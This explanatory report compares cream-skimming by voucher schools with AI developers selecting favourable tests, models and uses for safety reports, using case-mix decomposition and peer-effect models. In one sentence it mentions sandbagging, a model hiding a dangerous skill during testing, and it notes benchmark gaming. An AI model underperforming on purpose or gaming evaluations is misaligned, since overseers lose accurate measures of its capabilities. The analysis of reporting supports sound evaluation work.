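# Cream-skimming in school vouchers and in AI safety reporting: how providers select favourable cases, and how to detect it

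## What cream-skimming means, and what an AI safety report is

Cream-skimming means serving the easy or profitable customers and leaving the difficult or costly ones to others. People have accused telephone companies, mail carriers and hospitals of it, and it is a standard objection to school vouchers. Critics say that schools competing for public money will pick the pupils who are cheap and easy to teach, and will then look better than they are. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also compete, and they publish the results of safety tests they run on their own models. They have some say over which models, tests and uses those results cover. This raises the questions of whether an AI developer could skim cream as a school might, and how an outsider would know.

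### Vouchers, and the fear that schools will choose

A school voucher is public money that follows the pupil. As Le Grand (2011) describes in *Quasi-Market versus State Provision of Public Services*, the state gives parents a voucher worth a fixed amount, the parents give it to the school they prefer, and the school returns it to the state for payment. Open enrolment is similar, but the state pays each school directly, without vouchers, according to the number of children on its roll. Under both systems, a school's funding falls when pupils leave.

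The modern case for vouchers goes back to the economist Milton Friedman, whose *The Role of Government in Education* (1955) separated paying for schools from running them. He accepted that governments should pay, since educating a child also benefits neighbours who can't be charged for it, but he saw much less reason for governments to run the schools. They would set minimum standards, much as they inspect restaurants, and give parents a fixed sum per child per year to spend at any approved school. At the time, parents unhappy with the local school could move house or lobby politicians. A voucher would let them change schools without doing either, and Friedman expected many kinds of new schools to open in response. The idea is no longer fringe. Education Next's *Milton Friedman’s Foresight* judges that the scholarship tax credit in the One Big Beautiful Bill, the American budget law of 2025,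 will probably be the largest expansion of school choice in the country's history.

Friedman considered the worry that vouchers would divide children by class because "parents of a kind would flock together". He replied that neighbourhoods already sort children by background and that private school fees sort them again, so wider choice should reduce both kinds of sorting. But his reply addresses only how parents choose schools, not what happens when schools choose pupils.

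*Competition in Public Markets* (Fels and Biggar, 2017), a background paper for the OECD, explains that a voucher of fixed value pays the same for every pupil, although the cost of bringing pupils to a given standard varies widely. A school can therefore get ahead by teaching better or by choosing pupils who cost less to teach. The paper's example, taken from the economist Nicholas Barr, is New Zealand, where reforms gave parents some choice of school in 1989 and largely abolished the rules on admissions in 1991. Segregation rose as schools picked the pupils most likely to do well in exams, and in 2000 new legislation gave children back the right to a place at their local school.

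Competition is not bad in itself. MacLeod and Urquiola (2011) built a mathematical model in which schools compete on reputation. A free market tends to make these schools more productive if they cannot select by ability. With entrance exams, competition sorts pupils by ability, pupils put in less effort, and in some cases schools become less productive. Le Grand, who is sympathetic to choice in public services, also lists limits on selection by providers among the conditions for competition to work. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether schools can select in practice, and how much.

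### A working definition

In this report, a *provider* is the school or AI developer that serves the cases and is responsible for the results. A *case* is a unit that a provider can include or leave out, such as a pupil, a test item, a model release or a setting in which people use the model. The *eligible set* is all the cases that should count towards a result, whether or not anyone counted them.

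A provider cream-skims when it takes the easy or profitable cases and leaves the hard or costly ones, even though it has a duty to serve both or others judge it on both. The *remainder* is the cases it leaves and whoever has to serve them.

A charge of cream-skimming doesn't require bad intent, but it holds only if cases differ in difficulty or cost, the provider has some influence over which ones it takes, and the provider is accountable for more cases than it took.

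A provider can influence which customers it gets without refusing any. *Agora* (2025), a paper on pricing for the chips that run AI, gives an example. Suppose an established supplier charges everyone the same hourly price *P*, and a challenger charges *a* + *bθ*, where *θ* measures how intensively a customer uses the chip. A customer saves money by switching if *θ* < (*P* − *a*)/*b*. If *P* is $3, *a* is $1 and *b* is $4, every customer with *θ* below 0.5 moves to the challenger, and the heavier users stay with the established supplier. The paper calls this cream-skimming, but by the definition above it is ordinary business, because the challenger has no duty to serve heavy users. Similarly, Fels and Biggar point out that a school which expects parents to volunteer puts poorer families at a disadvantage, because they have less time to give.

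Self-selection by families is one of several things that produce flattering results and are easy to confuse with cream-skimming. A pro-voucher article from the Hoover Institution reports that in a privately funded programme in San Antonio's Edgewood district in 1998–99, 8 per cent of the voucher pupils were in special education, compared with 16 per cent of the pupils who stayed in the public schools. Families of disabled children may not have applied, or private schools may have turned the children away, or admitted them and then got them to leave, which is known as *push-out*. Private schools may also label fewer children as needing special education. Schools are responsible for refusal and push-out. But if the families never applied, and the school did nothing to discourage them, the school has not skimmed, although its results will be just as flattering.

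Cream-skimming is also different from doing the job badly. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026), a simulation study of hospital payment, distinguishes cream-skimming from "skimping", which is giving patients too little care. A hospital that admits everyone who arrives can still skimp on their care.

Teaching to the test distorts what a test measures without changing which cases are tested. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) describes how a test that many developers train towards can come to measure familiarity with the test instead of the underlying ability. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a suspected case in which developers seeking high scores on a well-known coding test choose training examples that closely resemble its questions, which has much the same effect as memorising the answers.

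Cream-skimming also differs from fraud, which involves false numbers. A provider can skim cream while publishing only true figures, which is a large part of why the practice is hard to catch. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* makes the same distinction for AI companies, setting aside outright fraud and training on the test questions before discussing the choice of favourable tests.

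Finally, a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. If a model conceals a dangerous skill during a test, its score is wrong, but this differs from cream-skimming because nobody left the case out.

### Three cases to try it on

A selective music school auditions every applicant and chooses among them by talent. This is honest specialisation, because the school's job is to train able musicians and nobody expects it to teach the rest. It is no longer honest specialisation if the head advertises the school's mathematics results against those of the neighbourhood school as proof of better teaching, since that is a claim about teaching pupils in general. The same is true if the school, choosing between two equally good violinists, rejects the dyslexic one to protect its exam average.

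A hospital that refers its hardest patients elsewhere may or may not be cream-skimming. Suppose a district hospital sends patients with severe burns to a regional unit, under an arrangement that makes the unit responsible for them. This is not cream-skimming, because those patients were never in the district hospital's eligible set. But another hospital is cream-skimming if it has the surgeons and beds for complicated hip operations and still sends the frailest patients away because they would hurt its budget or its death rate. The two hospitals could have identical referral rates, so the rate alone cannot show whether a hospital is cream-skimming.

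The eligible set can itself be disputed, as it is for American surgery centres. *The Causal Effect of Repealing Certificate-of-Need Laws for Ambulatory Surgical Centers* (2024) explains that federal rules let these centres treat only patients whose care should take no more than 24 hours and who will not need a hospital bed afterwards. Critics accuse the centres of cream-skimming, arguing that they draw away profitable patients whose fees would otherwise help hospitals pay for charity care. By the definition used here, long-stay patients do not count against a centre, because the rules forbid it to treat them. A centre skims only if it also avoids costly patients it could lawfully treat, though hospitals may be worse off even if it does not.

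Like the music school, a developer that sells only a coding tool has openly left uses such as medical advice and companionship to other providers. If it reports that the tool rarely produces harmful output when programmers use it, the claim fits the cases it has evidence for. But if it uses evidence only from programmers to report that the underlying model is safe in general use, it is making a claim about many cases for which it has no evidence.

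### What developers publish

A *safety report* is a developer's public account of the risks and safety tests of its models, published as a model card, system card or risk report. The developer writes the report, usually to accompany a new model, and often runs the tests too. Abdu and Jacobs add, in a law-journal essay, that the companies that build AI are also among the leading designers and marketers of the tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues is a review of the research by a large group of experts, not a safety report in this sense.

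A safety report consists mostly of results from *evaluations*, which are structured tests of a model. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* distinguishes evaluations of capabilities (what a model can do) from evaluations of propensities (what it is likely to do). A capability evaluation might test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, while a propensity evaluation might test whether it tends to deceive its users.

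A *benchmark* is a standardised evaluation. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) defines it as one or more datasets paired with a metric, which a research community adopts as a common way to compare methods. The simplest benchmark is a fixed list of questions and a rule for scoring the answers.

A *safeguard* is a measure that makes harm less likely, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or filtering out dangerous answers before they reach the user. Readers need to know whether the developer tested the model with its safeguards on or off, because a test with them off shows what the model could do if someone misused it, while a test with them on shows what an ordinary user would encounter.

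Readers often cannot judge the tests described in an AI safety report. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined the chemical and biological tests in three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a checklist of the details an outsider needs to judge a test. All three reports fell short on the same seven criteria. None included sample questions or fully explained how the testers had drawn out the model's best performance. The researchers had picked these reports because they were among the most detailed available. The models are now old and reporting may have improved, but the study gives a fair idea of what such reports are like.

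It also shows how much the meaning of a score depends on what it is compared with. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although one of the human scores came from a harder version of the test.

The law can define which pupils a school should serve, since a voucher programme can oblige every participating school to accept all applicants. AI developers have had looser duties. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* relays the finding that many companies have published voluntary safety frameworks, while only a few jurisdictions have begun to write such requirements into law. Where no law defines what a safety report should cover, the developer's own claim has to define it,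 so a developer that calls a model safe for general use should be judged on general use.

### Where selection can enter

A search of the web and research preprints found no work comparing voucher schools with AI developers. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) comes closest. It likens AI benchmarks to an examination system, scores to résumés, and leaderboards to performance reviews, but it does not address admissions. The link between vouchers and AI safety reports is therefore an untested analogy, so evidence of skimming by schools does not show that AI developers do the same.

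The analogy works only if "easy case" means something different in each setting. An easy case for a school is a pupil who is cheap to teach or likely to score well, while for a safety report it is a case likely to give a reassuring result. That may have little to do with whether the questions are easy for the model.

A developer could select favourable cases at four places, the earliest of which is deployment. Developers decide which customers and purposes to serve, much as a school decides whom to admit, and a safety record based on low-risk uses will look good.

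The *tested group* is the cases that someone actually tested, as opposed to those enrolled or in use. A school might excuse its weakest pupils from the exam. A developer might test one version of a model and release another, which is why the STREAM checklist includes stating the exact version.

The choice of test matters even when every model takes the same one. OpenAI's report on o3 included a virology troubleshooting test in which the model had to pick a single right answer, and o3 scored 59 per cent, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires every right answer. Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44 per cent on that version and o1 scored 35. The easier version probably hid a real gain in a worrying skill. But SecureBio published its recommendation for the harder version only after OpenAI's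 report came out, so the episode does not show that OpenAI chose the easier one to hide the gain.

The last place where selection can occur is publication. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) observe in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that companies now make their case mainly in press releases and blog posts, where they highlight results on benchmarks they chose. *Coverage* is the share of the eligible set that a published result rests on, so a developer with ten models in use that tests eight and publishes results for six has a coverage of 60 per cent. The missing four may be the worst of the ten, or minor variants that nobody needed to test. Withholding some details is also prudent, since a full account of a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon. In their scoring, Reed and colleagues gave developers credit for details withheld as sensitive if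 a third party had vouched for those details.

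## Two harms of selection: a misleading comparison and a worse-off remainder

People who object to cream-skimming in schools usually make two complaints, often together. One is that a selective school's results make its teaching look better than it is, so parents and officials misjudge which schools teach well. The other is that the pupils who stay at the ordinary school do worse once the strong pupils have left.

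Either harm can occur without the other. The selective school's results mislead even if losing strong classmates harms nobody, and the pupils who stay may suffer even if nobody publishes any results. The two harms also need different evidence. Arithmetic on the results can expose a misleading comparison, but showing harm to the pupils who stay requires estimating how they would have done if nobody had left.

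### A gap with no difference in teaching

Two invented schools, Hilltop and Riverside, have 100 pupils each. At both schools, 90 per cent of easy pupils pass and 50 per cent of hard ones do. Hilltop has 80 easy pupils and 20 hard ones, so 72 + 10 = 82 per cent of its pupils pass. Riverside has 20 easy pupils and 80 hard ones, so 18 + 40 = 58 per cent pass. Hilltop's pass rate is 24 points higher, even though an easy pupil would have the same chance of passing at either school, and so would a hard one.

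The whole gap comes from *case mix*, the proportions of easy and hard cases behind a result. To see this in general, write *s* for a group's share of a school's pupils and *r* for the pass rate within that group. A school's overall pass rate is the sum of *s* × *r* over the groups, and the gap between two schools splits exactly into two parts:

gap = Σ (average *r*) × (difference in *s*) + Σ (average *s*) × (difference in *r*)

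Each average is over the two schools. The first sum is the part due to case mix, and the second is the part due to performance with like cases. For Hilltop and Riverside, the first sum is 90 × 0.6 − 50 × 0.6 = 24, and the second is zero.

Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace the method to a 1955 paper by the sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, who built on earlier work on how much of the difference between two places' death rates came from differences in age. *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* applies it to breast cancer survival in Danish regions, and the method would work equally well for the rate at which an AI model refuses dangerous requests.

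Case mix can also make the better school look worse. Suppose Riverside improves its teaching until 95 per cent of its easy pupils and 60 per cent of its hard ones pass. It now does better than Hilltop with both kinds of pupil, but its overall pass rate is 67 per cent, still 15 points below Hilltop's. Hilltop's case mix gives it a 22.5-point advantage, which its lower pass rates within each group reduce by only 7.5 points.

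Those two figures depend a little on the choice of weights. They follow Kitagawa in averaging the two groups. The split is 24 and −9 if we value the difference in mix at Hilltop's pass rates, and 21 and −6 if we use Riverside's. Kitagawa also had a three-part version, which would put the disputed 3 points in a separate term for the interaction between mix and performance. Hilltop teaches worse on every version, but the size of the gap depends partly on which one we choose.

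Real differences between groups of pupils are large enough for this to matter. OECD (2026) reports that in PISA 2025, an international test of 15-year-olds, advantaged students scored 85 points higher in science than disadvantaged ones across OECD countries. If two schools taught identically, and their pupils came from these two groups in the same proportions as at Hilltop and Riverside, their average scores would differ by 0.6 × 85 = 51 points. For comparison, the OECD equates a fall of 28 points in reading with about one and a half years of learning. The gap due to intake alone is probably smaller than 51 points, because some of the 85-point difference may come from advantaged students going to better schools.

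The breakdown's accuracy depends on how well its categories capture the differences between pupils. Suppose Hilltop interviews applicants and takes the most motivated of the easy pupils. It will pass more than 90 per cent of them, and the excess will appear in the breakdown as performance. Oaxaca and Sierminska label that part of the gap "Residual", a more careful name because it includes everything the categories miss. The breakdown also cannot explain why the mixes of pupils differ. Hilltop's 24-point lead would be the same whether it turned hard pupils away or had few of them in its neighbourhood.

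However, Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the method requires only the proportions and rates for each group, not individual records, so a provider can disclose enough for the calculation without identifying anybody.

### What happens to the pupils who stay

This kind of breakdown can't show whether Riverside's pupils do worse *because* the others went to Hilltop. The most direct attempt to answer that question is *Estimating the Cream Skimming Effect of School Choice*, by the economists Altonji, Huang and Taber (2015). They use "cream skimming" more broadly than the definition given earlier, to cover any change in a school's make-up that follows from the choice programme, whether the new schools selected strong pupils or families chose to move them. They also include every way that change could affect the pupils who stay. The change in classmates could affect them directly, and a weaker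 intake might also make it harder to attract good teachers or leave fewer parents willing to help.

They start from the premise that a pupil's result depends on the pupil's own characteristics, the quality of the school, and chance. School quality depends in part on the average characteristics of the pupils there. *Z* stands for a pupil's own characteristics, *Z̄* for the average at that pupil's school before the programme, and *δ*, the *peer coefficient*, for how much a pupil's result changes when the school average rises by one unit. If the strong pupils leave and the average falls, the result of each pupil who stays drops by *δ* times that fall.

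Nobody knows who will stay under a hypothetical voucher, so Altonji and colleagues give each current pupil a weight *w*, which is that pupil's probability of staying divided by the average probability of staying. A pupil who is 10 per cent more likely than average to stay counts as 1.1 pupils. The weighted average over all current pupils then equals the average over the future stayers.

Two weighted averages are needed. Before the programme, the stayers' schoolmates have average characteristics E(*wZ̄*), where E stands for the mean over all current pupils. Afterwards, if nobody has transferred in, the stayers' schoolmates are simply the other stayers, and the average is E(*wZ*). Subtract one from the other, multiply by *δ*, and the result is

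effect on stayers = E[*w* × (*Z* − *Z̄*)*δ*] = Cov(*w*, (*Z* − *Z̄*)*δ*)

The last step holds because *Z* − *Z̄* averages zero over all current pupils, and when one of two quantities has a mean of zero, the mean of their product is their covariance. The effect is therefore the covariance between a pupil's relative probability of staying and the difference between that pupil and his or her schoolmates. Where several characteristics matter, such as income and earlier test scores, each difference is weighted by how much that characteristic affects other pupils. If pupils who are good for their schoolmates are less likely to stay, the covariance is negative and the stayers are worse off.

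A toy case makes this easier to follow. Half the pupils in a school are strong (*Z* = 1) and half are weak (*Z* = 0), so the average is 0.5. The peer coefficient is 0.1. Strong pupils stay with probability 0.8 and weak ones with probability 1.0, which averages 0.9. The weights are therefore 0.8/0.9 = 0.889 for the strong and 1.0/0.9 = 1.111 for the weak. A strong pupil's difference from the school average, multiplied by the peer coefficient, is 0.05, and a weak pupil's is −0.05. The effect is

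½ × 0.889 × 0.05 − ½ × 1.111 × 0.05 ≈ −0.0056

A direct count gives the same result. If 10 of the 50 strong pupils leave a group of 100, 40 strong and 50 weak pupils remain. The strong share therefore falls from 50 per cent to 44.4 per cent, and a tenth of that fall is 0.56 of a percentage point.

The effect disappears if any one of three conditions fails. If strong and weak pupils are equally likely to leave, the mix doesn't change. If *δ* is zero, the mix changes but nobody's results depend on it. The third condition is that schools are mixed to begin with. If all the strong pupils attend one school and all the weak ones another, and a fifth of the strong pupils leave, the public system loses some of its best pupils, but no pupil in either school has weaker schoolmates than before. Because the three factors multiply, the effect is large only if all of them are sizeable.

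### How large the harm is

To put numbers into the formula, Altonji and colleagues used the National Education Longitudinal Survey of 1988 (NELS:88), which began with 24,599 American eighth graders in 1,032 schools and followed samples of them into adulthood. They estimated how family background, test scores and behaviour predict whether a pupil attends a public high school, and how a school's make-up affects graduation. They then simulated a voucher, open to everyone and generous enough to move 10 per cent of public school pupils into private schools, and applied the formula to the pupils who would remain.

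The graduation rate of the stayers fell by 0.14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). For comparison, about 13.7 per cent of public school pupils dropped out.

That harm is very small for any one pupil, but it falls on many. If 10 per cent of pupils move, nine stay for every one who goes, and together those nine lose 9 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.013 of a graduation. Altonji and colleagues assume that moving raises a pupil's own chance of graduating by 0.06, which is in the range of estimates for Catholic high schools. The loss to the stayers therefore cancels about 20 per cent of the mover's gain, or about a third at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval. On these numbers, someone who cares mainly about the total will still find the voucher worth having, but someone who thinks it wrong to help one child when doing so harms nine others may not, however small each loss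 is.

The simulation also shows that the two harms can differ greatly in size. Altonji and colleagues combined each pupil's characteristics into a predicted chance of graduating. The average prediction among public school pupils fell by 0.0047, only because pupils with better prospects had left. This is more than three times the harm to the pupils who stayed. Treating the whole fall in public schools' graduation rates after the voucher as harm to those pupils would therefore badly overstate the harm.

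The peer coefficient is the least certain input to the 0.0014 figure. Its base estimate is 0.368, which means that if the average predicted chance at a school rose by 10 percentage points, graduation would rise by about 13.7 points, with the extra 3.7 coming from the pupils' effect on the school. But the confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.63. When Altonji and colleagues allowed for characteristics that the survey did not record, such as how much parents care about education, the estimate dropped to about 0.03, and the estimated harm nearly disappeared.

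Altonji and colleagues also tested assumptions that would make the harm large. If the tenth of pupils with the best predicted chances all left, and nobody else did, the stayers' graduation rate would fall by 0.0060. Added up over the nine stayers for each mover, that loss cancels nearly all of the mover's gain. If the peer coefficient were also 1, almost three times the base estimate, the rate would fall by 0.0163, and the stayers' total loss would be more than double the gain. The formula can therefore produce a large effect, and Altonji and colleagues attribute the small one they found to the three factors in combination. The pupils whom the voucher would move have clear advantages over those who stay. Their fathers have about 1.3 more years of education, and their predicted chance of graduating is 4.7 percentage points higher. But only one pupil in ten leaves, so the average at a stayer's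 school falls by much less than that, and with a peer coefficient of 0.368, only a little over a third of the fall reaches each stayer. The effect also depends on the programme's design. With a voucher restricted to the poorest fifth of families, the simulated effect on stayers was about zero, and if anything slightly positive. These simulated results can be checked against studies of which pupils actually move.

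Altonji and colleagues limit their conclusion to moderate programmes. They simulated a voucher that moves 30 per cent of pupils and found a fall of 0.0039, but they warn against relying on that estimate. A programme of that size could bring in many new private schools and lead families to move house, and it might change how willing voters are to pay for public schools. They are also cautious about charter schools (publicly funded schools run independently of the local district) that set out to attract highly motivated families, because the model of who chooses private school may not apply there.

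A mean loss of 0.0014 across the country is compatible with a much larger loss at a few schools. The estimate also excludes the programme's direct effect on school budgets, which could hurt the pupils who stay even if the peer coefficient were zero. For example, a school might have 80 pupils who cost $8,000 each and 20 who cost $16,000, and receive the average of $9,600 for each pupil. If ten of the lower-cost pupils leave, the school loses $96,000 of income but saves only $80,000, so it has $16,000 less than it needs for the 90 who remain.

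### Why an experiment would not settle it

Altonji and colleagues argue that even a trial introducing vouchers in randomly chosen districts could not isolate the effect on stayers, which is a reason to use a model instead.

A researcher could see which pupils in the voucher districts stayed and which moved, but could not tell which pupils in the other districts would have moved if offered a voucher. The stayers would therefore have no proper comparison group. Comparing them with all pupils in the other districts would repeat the misleading comparison, since the stayers would look worse merely because some strong pupils had left.

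Even if a researcher knew which pupils would have stayed, those pupils' results would reflect the combined effects of vouchers, which change school budgets as well as classmates and may push public schools to improve. The experiment could measure the programme's total effect on all pupils and would help to estimate the quantities in the formula, but it couldn't isolate the effect of losing strong schoolmates.

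*When Schools Compete, How Do They Compete?* examines the total effect of school choice in Chile, which offered vouchers nationwide in 1981. More than 1,000 private schools entered the market, and private enrolment rose by 20 percentage points, with larger increases in some places than others. Using data on about 150 municipalities, the study found no evidence that choice improved average test scores, grade repetition or years of schooling, though it did find more sorting of pupils between schools. An average over every pupil in a municipality doesn't change just because pupils swap schools, so the mix of pupils at each school can't inflate it. But an unchanged average could mean either that nobody was affected or that gains for pupils who changed schools offset losses for those who stayed.

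### Which harm matters where in AI

For AI safety reports, the main worry is the misleading comparison. For example, two models might each refuse 99 per cent of openly dangerous requests and 70 per cent of disguised ones. One developer uses a test in which nine requests in ten are openly dangerous, and reports a refusal rate of 96.1 per cent. The other uses a test split evenly between the two kinds, and reports 84.5 per cent. The models are equally safe on each kind of request, just as the two schools taught equally well.

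Selecting test questions does not leave anyone worse off in the way that selecting pupils can. A pupil who goes to Hilltop is no longer at Riverside, but any number of developers can use the same test question, and a question can't be harmed by being left out. People may still be harmed if a company relies on the 96.1 per cent figure and deploys the model to users who disguise their requests. But that harm comes from the misleading figure, and a breakdown by type of request would do a lot to prevent it. Because such a breakdown needs only shares and rates, a developer could publish it while keeping the dangerous questions secret.

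Selection in deployment can leave the excluded people worse off without producing a misleading comparison. For example, a developer might sell an assistant for office work, openly decline to serve people in a mental-health crisis, and publish accurate results for office work alone. People in crisis may then get a worse service, or none. Whether the developer has skimmed depends on whether it had a duty to serve them or is judged on doing so. Refusing may be the responsible choice if its model would handle them badly.

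The formula for stayers applies only to whether a provider's remaining users do worse because its easier users have left. If a rival draws away an AI company's low-risk customers, two of the formula's three factors are present: the company had a mix of users, and the low-risk ones were more likely to leave. The third factor, the peer coefficient, is doubtful. A teenager's schooling plausibly depends on who else is in the room, whereas a model can answer one user in the same way whoever else is using it. The remaining users could still do worse if fees from low-risk customers were paying for the staff who monitor high-risk use. They could also do better if a company whose users are mostly hard cases becomes better at handling them. An estimate from American high schools is no guide to the size or even the direction of such an effect.

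The misleading comparison can also leave the remainder worse off. Parents who take 82 and 58 per cent as measures of teaching have a reason to move their children from Riverside to Hilltop, and the parents of easy pupils may be the most able to do so. Similarly, an AI company that accepts high-risk users will probably record more incidents than one that avoids them, even if its safeguards are just as good. If buyers treat the incident count as a measure of safety and leave, the company has less money to spend on the users nobody else would take.

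## Why competition could make a provider select, and whether the reasons apply to AI developers

Critics of vouchers do not have to claim that worse people run private schools. Their argument is that competition rewards any school for choosing its pupils, and it rests on six premises:

1. (Flat reward) A provider earns no more, in money or reputation, for a hard case than for an easy one.
2. (Unequal cases) Some cases cost more to serve than others, or pull the provider's results down.
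3. (Recognition) The provider can tell beforehand which cases are hard.
4. (Discretion) It is free to refuse those cases or discourage them.
5. (Raw results) Buyers judge providers by their raw results, without allowing for case mix.
6. (Remainder) Somebody else has to serve the cases that the provider leaves.

A provider benefits from selecting if it gets the same reward for every case, some cases are harder than others, it can tell which are which, and it has some control over which it includes. If its results are also judged without adjusting for the difficulty of its cases, selecting makes it look better, which adds to the reward. What happens to the cases it leaves out isn't part of its motive, but is the reason other people should care.

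Critics make the same charge about other services that governments have opened to private competitors. *Competition between private and public providers with vouchers* (2025) lists transport, waste management and security alongside schools and health care. Freedman and Horner (2008), in *School Funding and Social Justice*, made the charge against English school funding and added that children who are harder to teach come disproportionately from poor homes.

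Admissions laws limit Discretion only partly. *Stress Testing a Quasi-Market* (Bergh and Wernberg, 2025) describes the rules in Sweden, where voucher schools may not choose pupils by ability or social background. A school can still open in a well-off area or admit from a waiting list, which favours parents who sign up early. Pupils whom the voucher schools don't admit are the responsibility of their municipality, which must offer a place to every child who lives there.

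It is hard to stop people relying on raw results, even where better figures exist. From 2006, English league tables included a measure of the progress pupils made at each school, but Chowdry, Greaves and Sibieta (2010), in *The pupil premium*, thought that most parents were probably more aware of the plain exam results. Experts can rely on raw comparisons too. Le Grand (2006), in *A better class of choice*, praises England's new independent treatment centres for operating considerably faster than the National Health Service average. He concedes that the average includes some more complex procedures than the centres normally perform, but says the gap is far too large for this to explain. He gives no figures adjusted for case mix.

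### What a flat payment rewards

If a school receives a payment *v* for each pupil, and a particular pupil costs *c* to teach, that pupil adds *v* − *c* to the school's surplus. A school that cared only about money would therefore admit pupils for whom *c* is less than *v* and avoid the rest. A school with more applicants than places has a stronger reason to select, because each pupil who is expensive to teach takes a place that a cheaper one could have had. It gains by refusing anyone who costs more than the next child in the queue, even if *v* would cover the cost.

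Suppose again that four pupils in five cost $8,000 a year to teach, one in five costs $16,000, and schools receive the average, $9,600, for each. An easy pupil brings a surplus of $1,600 and a hard one a loss of $6,400. A school with 100 places and an ordinary mix breaks even. If it fills every place with easy pupils, it makes $160,000. To earn that much with an ordinary mix, it would have to cut its costs by a sixth. Doing that while teaching just as well is much harder than finding 100 easy pupils in a large district where four in five are easy.

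In an ordinary market, rivals would cut their prices, which would reduce that surplus. Bergh and Wernberg point out that this can't happen in Sweden, where politicians fix the payment and parents pay no fees, so a school keeps whatever it saves.

Bergh and Wernberg assume that schools care only about profit to test what the rules would reward if nobody had a better motive. They don't believe the assumption is true, and non-profit foundations and associations run hundreds of Swedish schools. Le Grand calls providers who want to serve the public "knights" and those who are out for themselves "knaves". People who dislike competition in public services fear that it will replace knights with knaves. Le Grand replies that the public and private sectors both contain knights and knaves, so a government should design incentives with mixed motives in mind.

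The profit condition suggests that knights, too, can have a reason to select. If a school has no other funds, a devoted head teacher who admits a hard pupil at a loss of $6,400 has to take the money from the education of the children already there. The head teacher may therefore feel a duty to those children to refuse the pupil.

### Epple and Romano's hierarchy of schools

In this calculation, hard pupils are a burden because they cost more to teach. *Competition between Private and Public Schools, Vouchers, and Peer-Group Effects* (Epple and Romano, 1998) presents a model in which schools select by ability even though every school spends the same amount per pupil.

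Pupils in the model differ in ability and family income. As in the model of Altonji and colleagues, schoolmates affect one another's results, but here a school's quality is the average ability of its pupils. Public schools are free, while private schools seek profit and can charge each family a different price.

An able pupil is then worth money to a private school, because other families will pay more to be there. A simplified calculation shows how much. Suppose a school has *n* pupils of average ability *A*, and each family would pay *m* dollars more for every extra point on the average. A new pupil of ability *b* moves the average by (*b* − *A*)/(*n* + 1). Multiplied by *n* families paying *m* dollars a point, that comes to roughly

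value to the school = *m* × (*b* − *A*)

If *m* is $100, a pupil ten points above the average lets the school collect about $1,000 more in total from the other pupils, and a pupil ten points below costs it about $1,000. The school will therefore offer the abler pupil a discount of up to about $1,000 and want at least that much extra from the weaker one.

Private schools in Epple and Romano's model set prices this way. Able children from poor families get discounts, and less able children from rich families pay extra. This produces a strict hierarchy of schools, in which the best private school generally attracts the ablest and richest pupils, other private schools take those below them, and the free public schools are left with the poorest and least able. Ability and money can partly substitute for each other, so a clever child on a scholarship may sit next to a weaker one whose parents are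 in effect funding that scholarship.

*School Vouchers*, a survey of the research by Epple, Romano and Urquiola (2015), explains that in this model a flat voucher for everyone leads more private schools to open, each of lower quality than the one before. These schools draw off the richer and abler of the pupils still in public schools. If the voucher is small, the pupils who move get better schoolmates than they had. If it is large, the last to move leave public schools that earlier departures have already weakened, and the private schools they enter are fairly weak too. According to a University of Bristol summary of the 1998 paper, the voucher may leave some of the movers worse off, and it certainly harms everyone who stays behind.

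That last result depends on the assumption that schools never improve in response to competition, which critics of public schools would reject. Epple and colleagues accept that every pupil could gain if private schools taught much better and public schools copied them. But when economists fitted the model to American conditions, the abler and richer pupils gained while the others lost. *Competition Between Private and Public Schools* also tested the predictions about prices and sorting against data, and Epple and colleagues report that the data supported them.

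Altonji and colleagues showed that the size of peer effects is uncertain. But the pricing depends on what parents will pay for, whether or not they are right about those effects. Chowdry and colleagues cite an estimate that English parents will accept a school with one percentage point more pupils on free school meals, a common marker of poverty, only if its exam results are 1.77 percentage points higher. When a school facing such parents admits a poor child, it bears the cost of teaching the child and also becomes less attractive to other parents.

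### Paying more for hard cases

If a flat payment leads schools to select pupils, a government can vary the payment by pupil. In 1989 Le Grand proposed what he called a positively discriminating voucher, worth more for children from poor families or areas. In his foreword to Freedman and Horner's report, he welcomes its revival as the "pupil premium". In the example above, a government could pay $8,000 for each easy pupil and $16,000 for each hard one. The total bill would be the same, and a school would gain nothing by choosing between them.

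In 2006 Le Grand called cream-skimming "a real problem, especially in education", and listed other remedies. The government could insure providers against unusually expensive cases, or take admission decisions away from them. He thought adjusting payments to each user's likely cost would be complex, and suggested the simpler option of weighting them by the deprivation of the user's neighbourhood.

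The reply is sound in theory, but the premium has to be large. It must cover the extra cost of teaching the hard pupil and whatever the school loses by having lower results to show parents. Freedman and Horner proposed premiums of £500 to £3,000. Chowdry and colleagues, at the Institute for Fiscal Studies, calculated that English schools already received about £2,460 extra for each primary pupil on free school meals and £3,370 for each secondary pupil. Yet schools told a government survey that they spent £1,750 on each pupil with additional needs and would have to spend about £1,800 more to meet those needs. Pupils with special educational needs brought in a large premium and were still scarce in more autonomous schools, although their parents' preferences could also explain that. Chowdry and colleagues concluded that the pupil premium might slightly reduce covert selection but was unlikely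 to make schools seek out poor pupils.

Another difficulty is that a government pays by category, but a provider can see differences between individuals within a category. In *Curbing Creamskimming*, Courty, Kim and Marschke studied an American job-training programme that changed how much credit caseworkers got for enrolling people from different groups. When the credit for a group rose, caseworkers enrolled more people from it, and the additional recruits performed worse than the earlier ones, as one would expect if caseworkers had been taking the most promising members first. Higher credit reduced skimming between groups but left room for it within each group. Similarly, a school paid a premium for pupils from poor postcodes could admit the children from those areas who are easiest to teach.

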